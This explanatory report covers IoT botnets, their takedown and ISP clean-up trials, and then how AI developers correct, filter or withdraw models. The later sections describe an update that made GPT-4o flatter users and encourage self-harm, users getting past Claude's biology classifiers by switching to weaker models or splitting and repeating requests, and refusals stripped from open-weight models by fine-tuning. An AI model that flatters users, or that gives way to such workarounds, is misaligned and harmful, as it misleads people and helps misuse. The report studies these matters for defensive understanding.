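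More devices account for only part of the growth in attack size since 2016. An attack of 31.4 Tbps from one to four million devices averages between 8 and 31 megabits per second per device, about three to twelve times the estimate for the attack on Krebs. These figures are rough because nobody knows how many devices took part in either attack. But they suggest that the average infected device now has a much faster connection, so a badly secured device can do more damage than it could ten years ago.

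Renting such a botnet is cheap. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that distributors offered parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand US dollars. Operators can therefore make money from a botnet without having a target of their own.

### Which of these botnets are really Mirai?

News reports often call any botnet made of household devices a version of Mirai. Some of these botnets contain Mirai's code, but others may share only its targets and purpose.

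| Botnet | Relation to Mirai | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BASHLITE | Came earlier and worked in a similar way | Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai's list included most of its passwords |
| Variants of 2016–17 | Reuse Mirai's code | Antonakakis and colleagues matched them to text in the published code |
| Kimwolf | Probably reuses it | Clubic's *Kimwolf* (2026) calls it a Mirai variant |
| Aisuru | Uncertain | Researchers link it to Kimwolf, but Cloudflare's analysis of its malware does not mention Mirai |
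| JackSkid and Mossad | Similar devices and attacks; shared code not established | Official descriptions cover what the botnets did |

The evidence of Mirai code is strongest for the early variants because researchers compared the programs themselves. Press descriptions are weaker evidence, and Kimwolf's links to Aisuru do not show whether Aisuru contains Mirai code. The original code was public, so a developer could also have borrowed a few parts and written the rest.

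Zscaler's 92.9% figure for Mirai is, as Pogorelec reports it, a share of unique payloads, meaning different malware files. Operators compile Mirai separately for each type of processor and keep changing its password list, so a single family can produce a huge number of files. The figure is good evidence that people still build new versions of Mirai, but it doesn't measure the share of infected devices that Mirai controls.

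Mirai's share is much smaller when measured by the number of attacks. Yoachimik and Pacheco attributed almost 2% of network-layer attacks, which flood a target's connection, to versions of Mirai in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Cloudflare (2026) attributed 46.5% of the bytes it blocked in such attacks to Mirai. As worded, the report applies that percentage to August's total of 57.23 petabytes, but that total is only 21% of the quarter's 272.6 petabytes, so the 46.5% presumably covers all three months. Mirai may have grown over the year, but a few very large attacks can also account for much of the traffic while adding little to the count.

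### What happened after the 2026 takedown?

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had compromised more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The operation targeted the botnets' command-and-control systems, the servers through which operators give orders, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers. Akamai, which helped them, says the operation also shut down related DDoS-for-hire services.

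An operator who loses a control server can no longer reach the infected devices, but the devices are still not repaired. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) notes that the four botnets had been competing for the same vulnerable devices. Unless someone fixes or unplugs those devices, removing the four botnets leaves more devices for another botnet to infect.

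In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports that he faces up to ten years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors also announced seizures aimed at 45 DDoS-for-hire platforms, at least one of which had allegedly worked with Kimwolf.

The number of very large attacks rose after the March operation before it fell. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 805 network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps between April and June, compared with about 130 in the previous three months. The number dropped to 251 between July and September. Cloudflare thinks the police action may be part of the reason, but the delay makes it hard to be sure. Attackers had also shifted in the spring towards reflection, in which they send requests using the victim's address so that other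 people's servers flood the victim with replies. Large attacks can therefore increase even just after police disrupt the biggest botnets.

Operation PowerOFF also took place in the spring, with 21 countries taking down 53 domains linked to DDoS-for-hire services and making four arrests. Cloudflare saw overall attack traffic decline after an April peak and again suggested law enforcement as a possible cause. The two operations' effects are difficult to separate because they happened so close together.

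*Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in early September that police work had some effect, but that new "super-botnets" and hijacked cloud servers were making attacks more intense. Cloudflare's figures for July to September show nearly the opposite, with fewer giant attacks and many more small ones. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks that quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them were below 1 Gbps. Woollacott wrote before the quarter ended, so the two accounts may mostly describe different months.

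The small attacks still matter, since 100 megabits per second can be enough to overwhelm a server or website. In August, five months after the takedown, one attack that Cloudflare classified as Mirai lasted more than 49 hours. By the autumn, it was also tracking new botnet variants, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

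## How can defenders limit the harm from devices they cannot patch?

A device's maker often can't contact its owner, but the owner's internet provider can, because it assigns each connection an IP address and records which customer had it. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reported that more than 87% of the addresses showing Mirai infections between January 2016 and April 2018 were on consumer broadband networks. It also measured how well one provider could get its customers to clean their devices.

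### The quarantine network

The provider was the second largest in its European country, with several million customers. Every day it received a list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that tracks compromised machines. If an address belonged to a home customer, the provider moved that customer's connection into a quarantine network, known in the industry as a walled garden. From there the customer could reach only 41 approved websites, including antivirus tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page about the infection and how to remove it.

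The provider couldn't tell which device was infected, so its advice had to suit all of them. By the end of the study, it was asking customers to identify their connected devices, change the passwords on them, restart them, reset the router and change the router's password. Customers could restore their connection at once by filling in a form about what they had done, or ask the provider's staff for help. Anyone who did neither was released from quarantine after 30 days. Nobody checked that the device was clean, so the provider learned that a clean-up had failed only if the customer appeared on Shadowserver's list again. It withdrew the self-release option after two quarantines within 30 days.

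### What the trial found

The researchers observed 97 quarantined customers between June and October 2017. From November they ran a randomised trial with another 123 customers. They quarantined 40 with clearer instructions than before, sent only an email to 40, and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks. For comparison, they followed infected customers of the provider's business service and of its cheaper brand, neither of which sent notices about infected devices.

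The researchers counted customers as clean if they no longer appeared in Shadowserver's reports or in data from a network telescope and a set of honeypots (decoys that imitate vulnerable devices). A clean-up counted as a failure if the customer reappeared in any of these sources during the three weeks after the 14-day trial period.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
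|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, original instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%, since 74% of the customers who were not notified were also clean after two weeks. These percentages correspond to about three of 40 quarantined customers still infected, compared with 11 of 43 who were not notified. The difference is statistically significant but based on very few people. The gain in speed is clearer, with 88% of quarantined customers clean after five days, compared with 60% of those who were not notified.

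Email had no observable effect, though a group of 40 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers interviewed 16 of the email recipients, and only half remembered getting the message, which could explain a lack of benefit. The clearer instructions made no detectable difference either.

Many infections ended without any notice, most likely because people switched off the device, which removes Mirai. About 37% of the infections in the group without notice showed up once or twice and were gone within an hour. Business customers probably leave their equipment running, which would explain why their infections lasted longest. (The text of the paper gives their clean-up rate as 55%, slightly below the figure in its results table.)

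### Why didn't the devices catch Mirai again?

The researchers infected seven real devices with Mirai in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet to see how quickly the malware would return. Six were reinfected, after average times ranging from just under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

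Yet only five of the 97 customers in the observational study reappeared in the data over the following five months. Some had evidently done more than restart a device. Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected something, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. Only one mentioned updating firmware. Others had misunderstood the problem, and about a third of quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which can't remove malware from a camera. Even so, about 90% of these customers were free of infection within two weeks.

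None of this explains why most of the customers who received no notice also disappeared from the data for at least three weeks. They had no particular reason to change a password or unplug anything. Çetin and colleagues ruled out changes of address using the provider's records, and they had made sure that these customers received no other security warning. They thought it unlikely that other malware had taken over the devices unnoticed, but they could not rule it out, and they called the result a mystery.

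### The later trials

A second trial gives some support to the idea that other malware had since infected the devices. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) studied 177 infected customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary in 2019. Unlike the first trial, it counted any connection that was scanning the internet as infected, even if the scans lacked Mirai's distinctive pattern. Among customers who answered a telephone survey, 90% of those in quarantine were clean after two weeks, compared with 23 of the 45 (51%) who had not been notified.

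That 51% is well below the 74% in the earlier trial. The stricter count may be one reason, since some of the devices that seemed to recover on their own in 2017 could have been infected with something else. The mix of devices had also changed, which may be another. About a third of the people surveyed blamed a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and many of the Raspberry Pis ran home-automation software with a newly discovered flaw. The software's developers had released a fix in May, and eight people who had received no notice said they had installed an update.

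The trial could not show whether email helped, because the email group was too small. A mail server fault kept emails from reaching 43 customers, so the researchers moved them to the group that received no notice. That left 16 people in the email group. Of the 11 who took part in the survey, eight had clean devices.

In the survey, only 24% of those notified took all five recommended steps, but 92% took at least one. Clean-up was 54% less likely to succeed when there were signs of competing malware on the same connection, either because two kinds of malware were competing for one device or because the household had more than one infected device.

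Both trials dealt with malware that a restart removes. In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022) studied QSnatch, which infects QNAP storage devices and survives a restart. QSnatch also interferes with firmware updates by changing the address the device downloads them from. QNAP's removal instructions had 84 actions, which the provider condensed into nine steps. After 180 days, about 30% of the QSnatch infections remained, compared with none of the Mirai infections.

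Notices mattered more for QSnatch, because it didn't go away by itself. While the provider was changing its systems, some customers got their first email months late, and they stayed infected until it came. Nearly half of the interviewed customers whose records were complete had cleaned their device within two days of the first email. Email may therefore be worth sending when a restart doesn't remove the malware, at least to people like these, most of whom worked in IT.

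### Why few providers quarantine customers

A quarantine costs the provider money and mostly benefits other providers' customers, who are the usual victims of an infected camera's attacks. About half of the quarantined customers in the first trial called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got an email. Among the 97 customers in the observational study, 18 complained that they could not work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Winning a new customer is expensive, so even a few angry customers may deter a provider from using quarantines.

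Only a fraction of providers had a quarantine network at the time, and Çetin and colleagues doubted that many more would build one without some legal responsibility for infections on their networks. Providers also can't quarantine customers they don't know are infected, and Shadowserver's list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the network telescope recorded.

### Filtering and isolation

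It is cheaper for a provider to block the traffic that spreads malware. Programs on a device accept connections through numbered ports, and Telnet normally uses port 23. If the provider blocks port 23, outsiders can no longer try passwords there, and the owner doesn't have to do anything.

Making vulnerable ports unreachable seems to have achieved less than one would hope. Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, followed 342 broadband providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. By the end, more than three quarters had fewer customers with reachable Telnet and file-transfer ports, but the reductions had no significant effect on Mirai infections. The most likely explanation is that newer versions of Mirai had switched to other ports. By 2018 most were using web ports. Many owners view their cameras through these ports when away from home,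 so blocking them would also stop legitimate use.

Providers in the top quarter for reducing other infections of connected devices had Mirai rates at least 48% lower than those in the bottom quarter. The data can't separate a provider's work from its customers' efforts, so this is weaker evidence for clean-up than the randomised trial. Noroozian and colleagues also point out that infections might have been even higher if nobody had closed ports.

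Filtering works better close to the device, where the person setting the rules knows what the device is for. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of its network and allow it to exchange data only with the computer that stores its images. An attacker elsewhere then can't reach the scanner to exploit its flaw, and if the scanner becomes infected, it can't attack anyone outside. During the WannaCry attack, some NHS staff unplugged their scanners. Restricting a scanner's connections instead lets clinicians keep receiving images, but somebody has to work out which connections it needs.

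A 2019 internet standard called Manufacturer Usage Description would make it easier to limit the harm from small devices. The maker publishes a list of the connections a product needs, and the owner's network blocks all others. But a company that has stopped writing patches is unlikely to write such lists for its old products.

Households rarely do anything like this. An ordinary home router protects a lot of badly made equipment by blocking most incoming connections, unless the owner or a device has opened a port. However, it doesn't separate the devices inside the home from each other, and Kimwolf exploited that gap.

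### Absorbing attacks and seizing servers

The target of an attack can also defend itself without help from the owners of the infected devices. Protection companies receive a website's traffic at data centres around the world, discard the part that looks like an attack and pass on the rest. This works against any kind of device, but it needs enormous capacity. The Mirai attack of 2016 kept Brian Krebs's site offline for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Akamai had been protecting the site for free and asked him to leave because the attack was causing trouble for its paying customers. In May 2025 a botnet sent the site ten times as much traffic as the 2016 attack, apparently as a test.

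Absorbing an attack leaves the botnet intact, and the defender has to buy more capacity as botnets grow. Seizing the control servers, as the authorities did in March 2026, cuts off the operator. It can also help with the clean-up, because infected devices keep trying to contact their old server. Investigators can direct that traffic to their own computer, known as a sinkhole, and collect the devices' addresses. Shadowserver's lists come partly from sinkholes, so a seizure can help providers identify which customers to contact.

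Some malware is built to keep working after it loses a server. QSnatch, for example, keeps generating new domain names to check for instructions, so defenders can't cut it off by seizing one of them.

### Removing malware by court order

The FBI has gone further and removed malware from private devices itself. In December 2023 it deleted the KV Botnet malware from hundreds of small routers in the United States. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had been routing its traffic through them to hide the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that their manufacturers no longer supported. Since 2016, US court rules have allowed one judge to approve remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need to ask each owner first.

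The FBI tested the procedure on the relevant models beforehand. The procedure deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the botnet. The FBI then notified the owners, or asked their internet providers to do so when it couldn't find their contact details.

An FBI operation took vulnerable routers away from the hacking group Volt Typhoon, but only for a time. The FBI had no patch to install, and restarting a router removed the block it had put in place. The warrant also covered only devices in the United States. When the U.S. Justice Department announced the operation in January 2024, it said the routers were still vulnerable and urged owners to replace them.

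A judge had approved the government agency's changes in advance, and the routers kept working normally, though some people will still object to an agency changing their router without asking, even for their benefit. An earlier attempt to solve the same problem did not have a judge's approval, and the devices it changed did not keep working normally.

### BrickerBot

In spring 2017, the security company Radware discovered BrickerBot, malware that broke into devices to disable them. Like Mirai, it logged in over Telnet with factory passwords. It then ran commands that overwrote the device's storage and cut its internet connection. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, presented it as a response to Mirai. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

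BrickerBot did solve a problem that lawful methods leave open, because a disabled camera can't join another botnet. The camera's owner also notices that something is wrong and may demand a refund from the shop or the maker.

But BrickerBot did this by destroying the property of people who had simply bought a bad product. That is a crime in most countries, and many victims would not have known why their device had stopped working. Janit0r also couldn't know what each device was for, and breaking a camera that watches a patient could be far more dangerous than breaking one that watches a garden. In April 2017, malware disabled the modems of customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider. They lost internet and telephone service, which could have kept some of them from calling an ambulance. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network at the time, though he thought other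 malware might have caused some of the damage.

BrickerBot is also unlikely to have made a lasting difference. Kaspersky still ranked Mirai as the leading malware family on connected devices in 2019, with 21% of infections. Manufacturers kept selling products with weak passwords, so new devices replaced the ones BrickerBot had removed. BrickerBot may have permanently disabled some of the devices that disappeared from Çetin's study, since the two overlapped by several months. But that is a guess, and customers would probably have complained if their equipment had suddenly stopped working.

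### What the measures depend on

Absorbing attack traffic works no matter whose devices are attacking. The other measures rely on some or all of these facts about the devices:

- The device has a network address. An infected camera gives itself away by scanning, attacking or contacting its control server, and each of these reveals where it is. A device that never connects to anything is much harder to find, but it can't attack anyone over the internet either.
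- An identifiable provider stands behind the address. The provider can look up the customer, send a message or restrict the connection. Even the FBI needed providers to reach some of the routers' owners. This helps only if the provider is willing to act, and many are not.
- The owner does not want the device infected. Customers in the Dutch trial could leave quarantine by submitting an empty form, so someone who wanted to keep the malware could have done so with a few clicks. The system worked because hardly anyone did. Owners may be slow or confused about what to do, but they have no reason to resist.
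- The device has a limited life. Cameras and routers break or become too slow, and governments can order their own agencies to replace old equipment. Defenders therefore have to contain a vulnerable device only until someone throws it away, although for a hospital scanner or a factory controller that may take decades.

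## What happens when a developer tries to correct or withdraw a published model?

The provider of a hosted AI model can retrain it, change the filters around it, retire it or ban a customer without anyone's agreement, and the change takes effect immediately. A home internet provider that finds an infected camera has less control, because it has to persuade the owner to deal with it.

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. OpenAI could take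 down its own page for gpt-oss-120b, but every existing copy would keep working.

A developer who controls a model centrally can spread a fault to users as quickly as a correction. ChatGPT users were moved to the flattering version of GPT-4o without choosing it, and they could not stay on the older one. Someone who runs an open-weight model can test a new version before switching and keep the old one if it works better.

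### How Anthropic responded to biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's model, Claude, for work that could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to work at a military research institute, altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays that disguised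 the traffic's origin, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Its customers could still reach Claude through partner services that keep no record of requests.

The classifiers were harder to get around than the bans. Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 after Sonnet 4 was retired, because the classifiers on its stronger models blocked the topic. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, although it is judging its own product.

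### Why a correction is not a bug fix

Retraining and filtering do not remove a behaviour the way a patch removes a bug. Once a programmer adds a missing check, the software always rejects the input that used to cause the fault. Retraining only makes a harmful answer less likely, and nobody can test every possible wording of a request. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training, so an answer the model now refuses to give may still be recoverable.

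In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he split the job into small, innocent-looking pieces. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user asked again.

Filters have a different weakness, because somebody has to decide what they should block. In two of the five biological cases, researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter one would also have blocked useful medical research, since similar work on toxins can lead to new painkillers. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was to restrict them to users it had vetted.

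Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did, removes a fault that an update introduced, but it also brings back any faults the earlier version had.

A provider also has no control over what runs outside its own service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the platform ran on the customer's premises with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it.

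Anthropic also accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its own Qwen models. Anthropic can close the accounts involved, but it can't take back the text. It warns that the safeguards on Claude do not carry over to a model trained this way.

### From one download to many models

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers replace a harmful open-weight model with a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner. By the time a replacement is released, the old files may have spread far beyond the developer's page.

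Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5, in August 2025. On 4 September, around the time Microsoft took the original down, a user called aoi-ot uploaded a full copy of the larger version to Hugging Face. AEmotion Studio, a software developer, then copied that upload. Its *VibeVoice* page explains that the company wanted all the files for its own program, MAESTRO, in one place.

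The larger version takes up 17.6 gigabytes, too much for many home graphics cards. MAESTRO stores each weight less precisely as it loads the model, which cuts the memory needed to about 8 gigabytes. Anyone with a saved copy can do this without Microsoft's involvement.

Users can also change what a model does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. They can merge models too, for example by averaging the weights of two with the same structure. If a developer later withdraws one of the originals, the merged model still contains part of it, and nobody can cleanly separate that part from the rest.

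Copies can also appear under new names. Microsoft researchers made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, a model published by the French company Mistral AI. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, offered WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, so a search for "WizardLM" could easily have missed it.

Casper and colleagues describe methods for reconstructing the family tree of a group of models from their weights alone, and for testing whether two models were trained independently. The UK AI Security Institute thinks people could defeat such methods with some effort, but still considers them useful, much as fingerprints are. The methods also require access to the model files. The NTIA notes in *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, that an altered model is difficult to monitor unless the person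 who made it uploads it publicly.

The same freedom lets users correct a model without waiting for its developer. NTIA gives the example of a company that turns a general model into an online therapy chatbot and can add filters for harmful mental health advice that the original developer might never have considered. A user who has built a product on a particular version also does not have to worry that the developer will retire that version.

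### LLaMA, March 2023

When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Torrents let people download files from each other's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

Meta asked websites to take down unauthorised copies of LLaMA but kept supplying the model to approved researchers, so it was trying to enforce limits on access rather than withdraw the model. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had released llama.cpp, software that could run a compressed LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

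Interest in LLaMA grew after the leak. Some of the work that followed used copies that Meta had authorised, so the leak doesn't account for all of the growth, but there is no sign that the takedown requests reduced use. In July, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In an explanation quoted by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). They had last released a model months earlier and did not know the new procedure, they said. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication, according to a news report relayed by Slashdot.

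Microsoft took down the official copies of the model on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority found that the WizardLM group's chat server appeared to contain a link to a list of mirrors.

Microsoft had not tested the model for toxicity, but that does not mean the model was dangerous. OctoAI had the weights, so it could run its own toxicity tests, and it published the results. However, OctoAI sold access to the model and so had an interest in a good result.

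Nobody can say whether withdrawing WizardLM-2 reduced its use, because the model had been public for only a few hours and there was no earlier level of use to compare with. The withdrawal probably put off people who would have tried the model only from an official Microsoft page. Others could download it from the mirrors or use it through OctoAI without downloading anything.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

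Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, had been public for almost two years when its developer, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that LAION, a large collection of images used to train such models, included child abuse material. They had also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The report's author, David Thiel, wanted such models withdrawn from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

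Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests a connection with Thiel's findings, but the removal may have been routine.

The removal caused some inconvenience. Many altered versions of Stable Diffusion circulate as single files, and Diffusers, a widely used program, fetched their settings from Runway's page. Once the page was gone, the program could no longer do this for people without a saved copy. On 30 August, a Hugging Face user, dn6, posted a solution that pointed the program to another copy of the model.

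Other copies of Stable Diffusion v1-5 remained available after Runway removed its own. DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page still offered the model as an online service in September 2025, and a mirror described in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, two years after the removal. Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each copy, so even a complete record for Runway's page would not show how many people switched to another copy. People using files saved on their own computers don't appear in any count.

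### VibeVoice, September 2025

Microsoft's VibeVoice model can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and can imitate a person from a short recording. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, 11 days after the release, because it had found people using the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Microsoft did not describe these uses.

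AEmotion Studio says Microsoft also removed the larger version of the model. Its mirror now offers that version and the missing code, which other users had preserved. The mirror repeats Microsoft's warning against imitating anyone without consent, but also lists voice cloning among the model's features.

AEmotion Studio claims that Microsoft's protections are built into the weights and remain in the mirrored copy. This can't be true of one listed protection, a log of users' requests, because Microsoft can keep that log only when people use the model on Microsoft's computers.

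Microsoft never withdrew the smaller version completely. In July 2026, it was still available in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, which showed about 35,000 downloads for it, a figure that normally covers the past month. The same collection showed 649,000 downloads for VibeVoice-Realtime, which Microsoft released in December 2025. According to AEmotion Studio, Realtime comes with 25 preset voices, and Microsoft has not published the component that users would need to add their own.

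Realtime, a newer model that makes impersonation harder, is much more popular than the older one. This is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's advice on replacing harmful models, but it is weak evidence that the advice works, because Realtime is designed for live speech with one speaker and many of its users may never have wanted the older model. The figures also exclude the mirrors.

Microsoft may have since withdrawn another release, the Mage-Flow family of image models. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, on an anonymous website, reports that the models disappeared and that users responded by sharing mirrors. It gives no reason for the removal, which no stronger source has confirmed.

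### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform can delete a model's page even when the person who uploaded it objects. In 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it described as leaked intellectual property. IEEE Spectrum reports that Stability AI had helped fund the model. In a public discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the model's ownership as disputed and warned that it might disable the page. It closed the matter when Stability AI withdrew the request.

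Removing a model from one platform can move it to another. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. People had used such models to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the files, which was fair to the models' makers but also gave other users time to organise an effort to copy and save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

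A shared list of banned files might have stopped some of these uploads. Platforms can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so compressed or fine-tuned versions would get through. The methods for tracing a model's ancestry could catch more of these versions, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to build the methods into their systems.

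Platforms are also not always consistent about which models they remove. Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. One of its founders said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software. In *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, 404 Media found that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

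### What licences can do

Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model files. The licence has no clause for recalling copies that people already have, and AEmotion Studio relies on it to justify the mirror.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a stricter license, CreativeML Open RAIL-M. It forbids certain uses, including harming or exploiting children, and anyone who passes on an altered version must include the same restrictions. Users must also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The developer reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but the published weights include no mechanism for doing so.

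Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, a user who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model and must then delete it. This gives Meta some power over a company that has built a product on Llama 2, since Meta can find the company and take it to court, but very little over an anonymous person running the model at home.

### Why withdrawal is not recall

When a developer takes down its own copy of a model, anyone who still wants it has to find a mirror and decide whether to trust the uploader. This can matter for security because some model files can run hidden commands when a program opens them. The preset voices for VibeVoice-Realtime use such a format. Nothing suggests that AEmotion Studio's copies are harmful, but a user who downloads them has to trust AEmotion Studio as well as Microsoft.

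These obstacles probably deter people who are only curious. They do not amount to a recall, because they do not affect someone who has already saved the weights and may not know the developer has withdrawn the model.

Microsoft lost control of WizardLM-2 within a few hours of publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a small group access first, so that a developer can find problems and change its plans before full release. Meta limited access to LLaMA to approved researchers, but it gave them the weights themselves, and the model leaked within about a week.

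## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can alter?

A developer cannot recall a published model, so the model's safeguards have to keep working on other people's computers. Most fail once someone with a copy tries to remove them.

Hosted models rely heavily on filters that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, and Casper and colleagues describe switching it off as trivial. The UK AI Security Institute still considers published filters useful, because they protect against accidental harm and companies can build them into products. A bank that sets up a customer chatbot, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on.

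### What refusal training leaves in place

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds, but whatever it learned about toxins or explosives in pretraining is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay underneath. A little more fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

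Removing a model's refusals takes little work because nobody has to teach the model anything new. The person doing it doesn't need to understand chemistry, for example, because the model has already learned it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight model developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

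Hosted models have weak safeguards too. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers who word their inputs carefully can get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. But the provider of a hosted model may notice the attempts and can respond. Someone who alters a downloaded model has to do it only once, out of the developer's sight, and can then publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

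### How common are altered models?

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried in the Irish Times). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused to answer. Google told the Financial Times that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own before launch.

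*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, found more than 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count covers only one popular method of removing refusals, so the full number is higher. But it can include many versions of the same original model, and it doesn't show how many people use them. The developer of one tool for altering models told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times, but that is his own figure.

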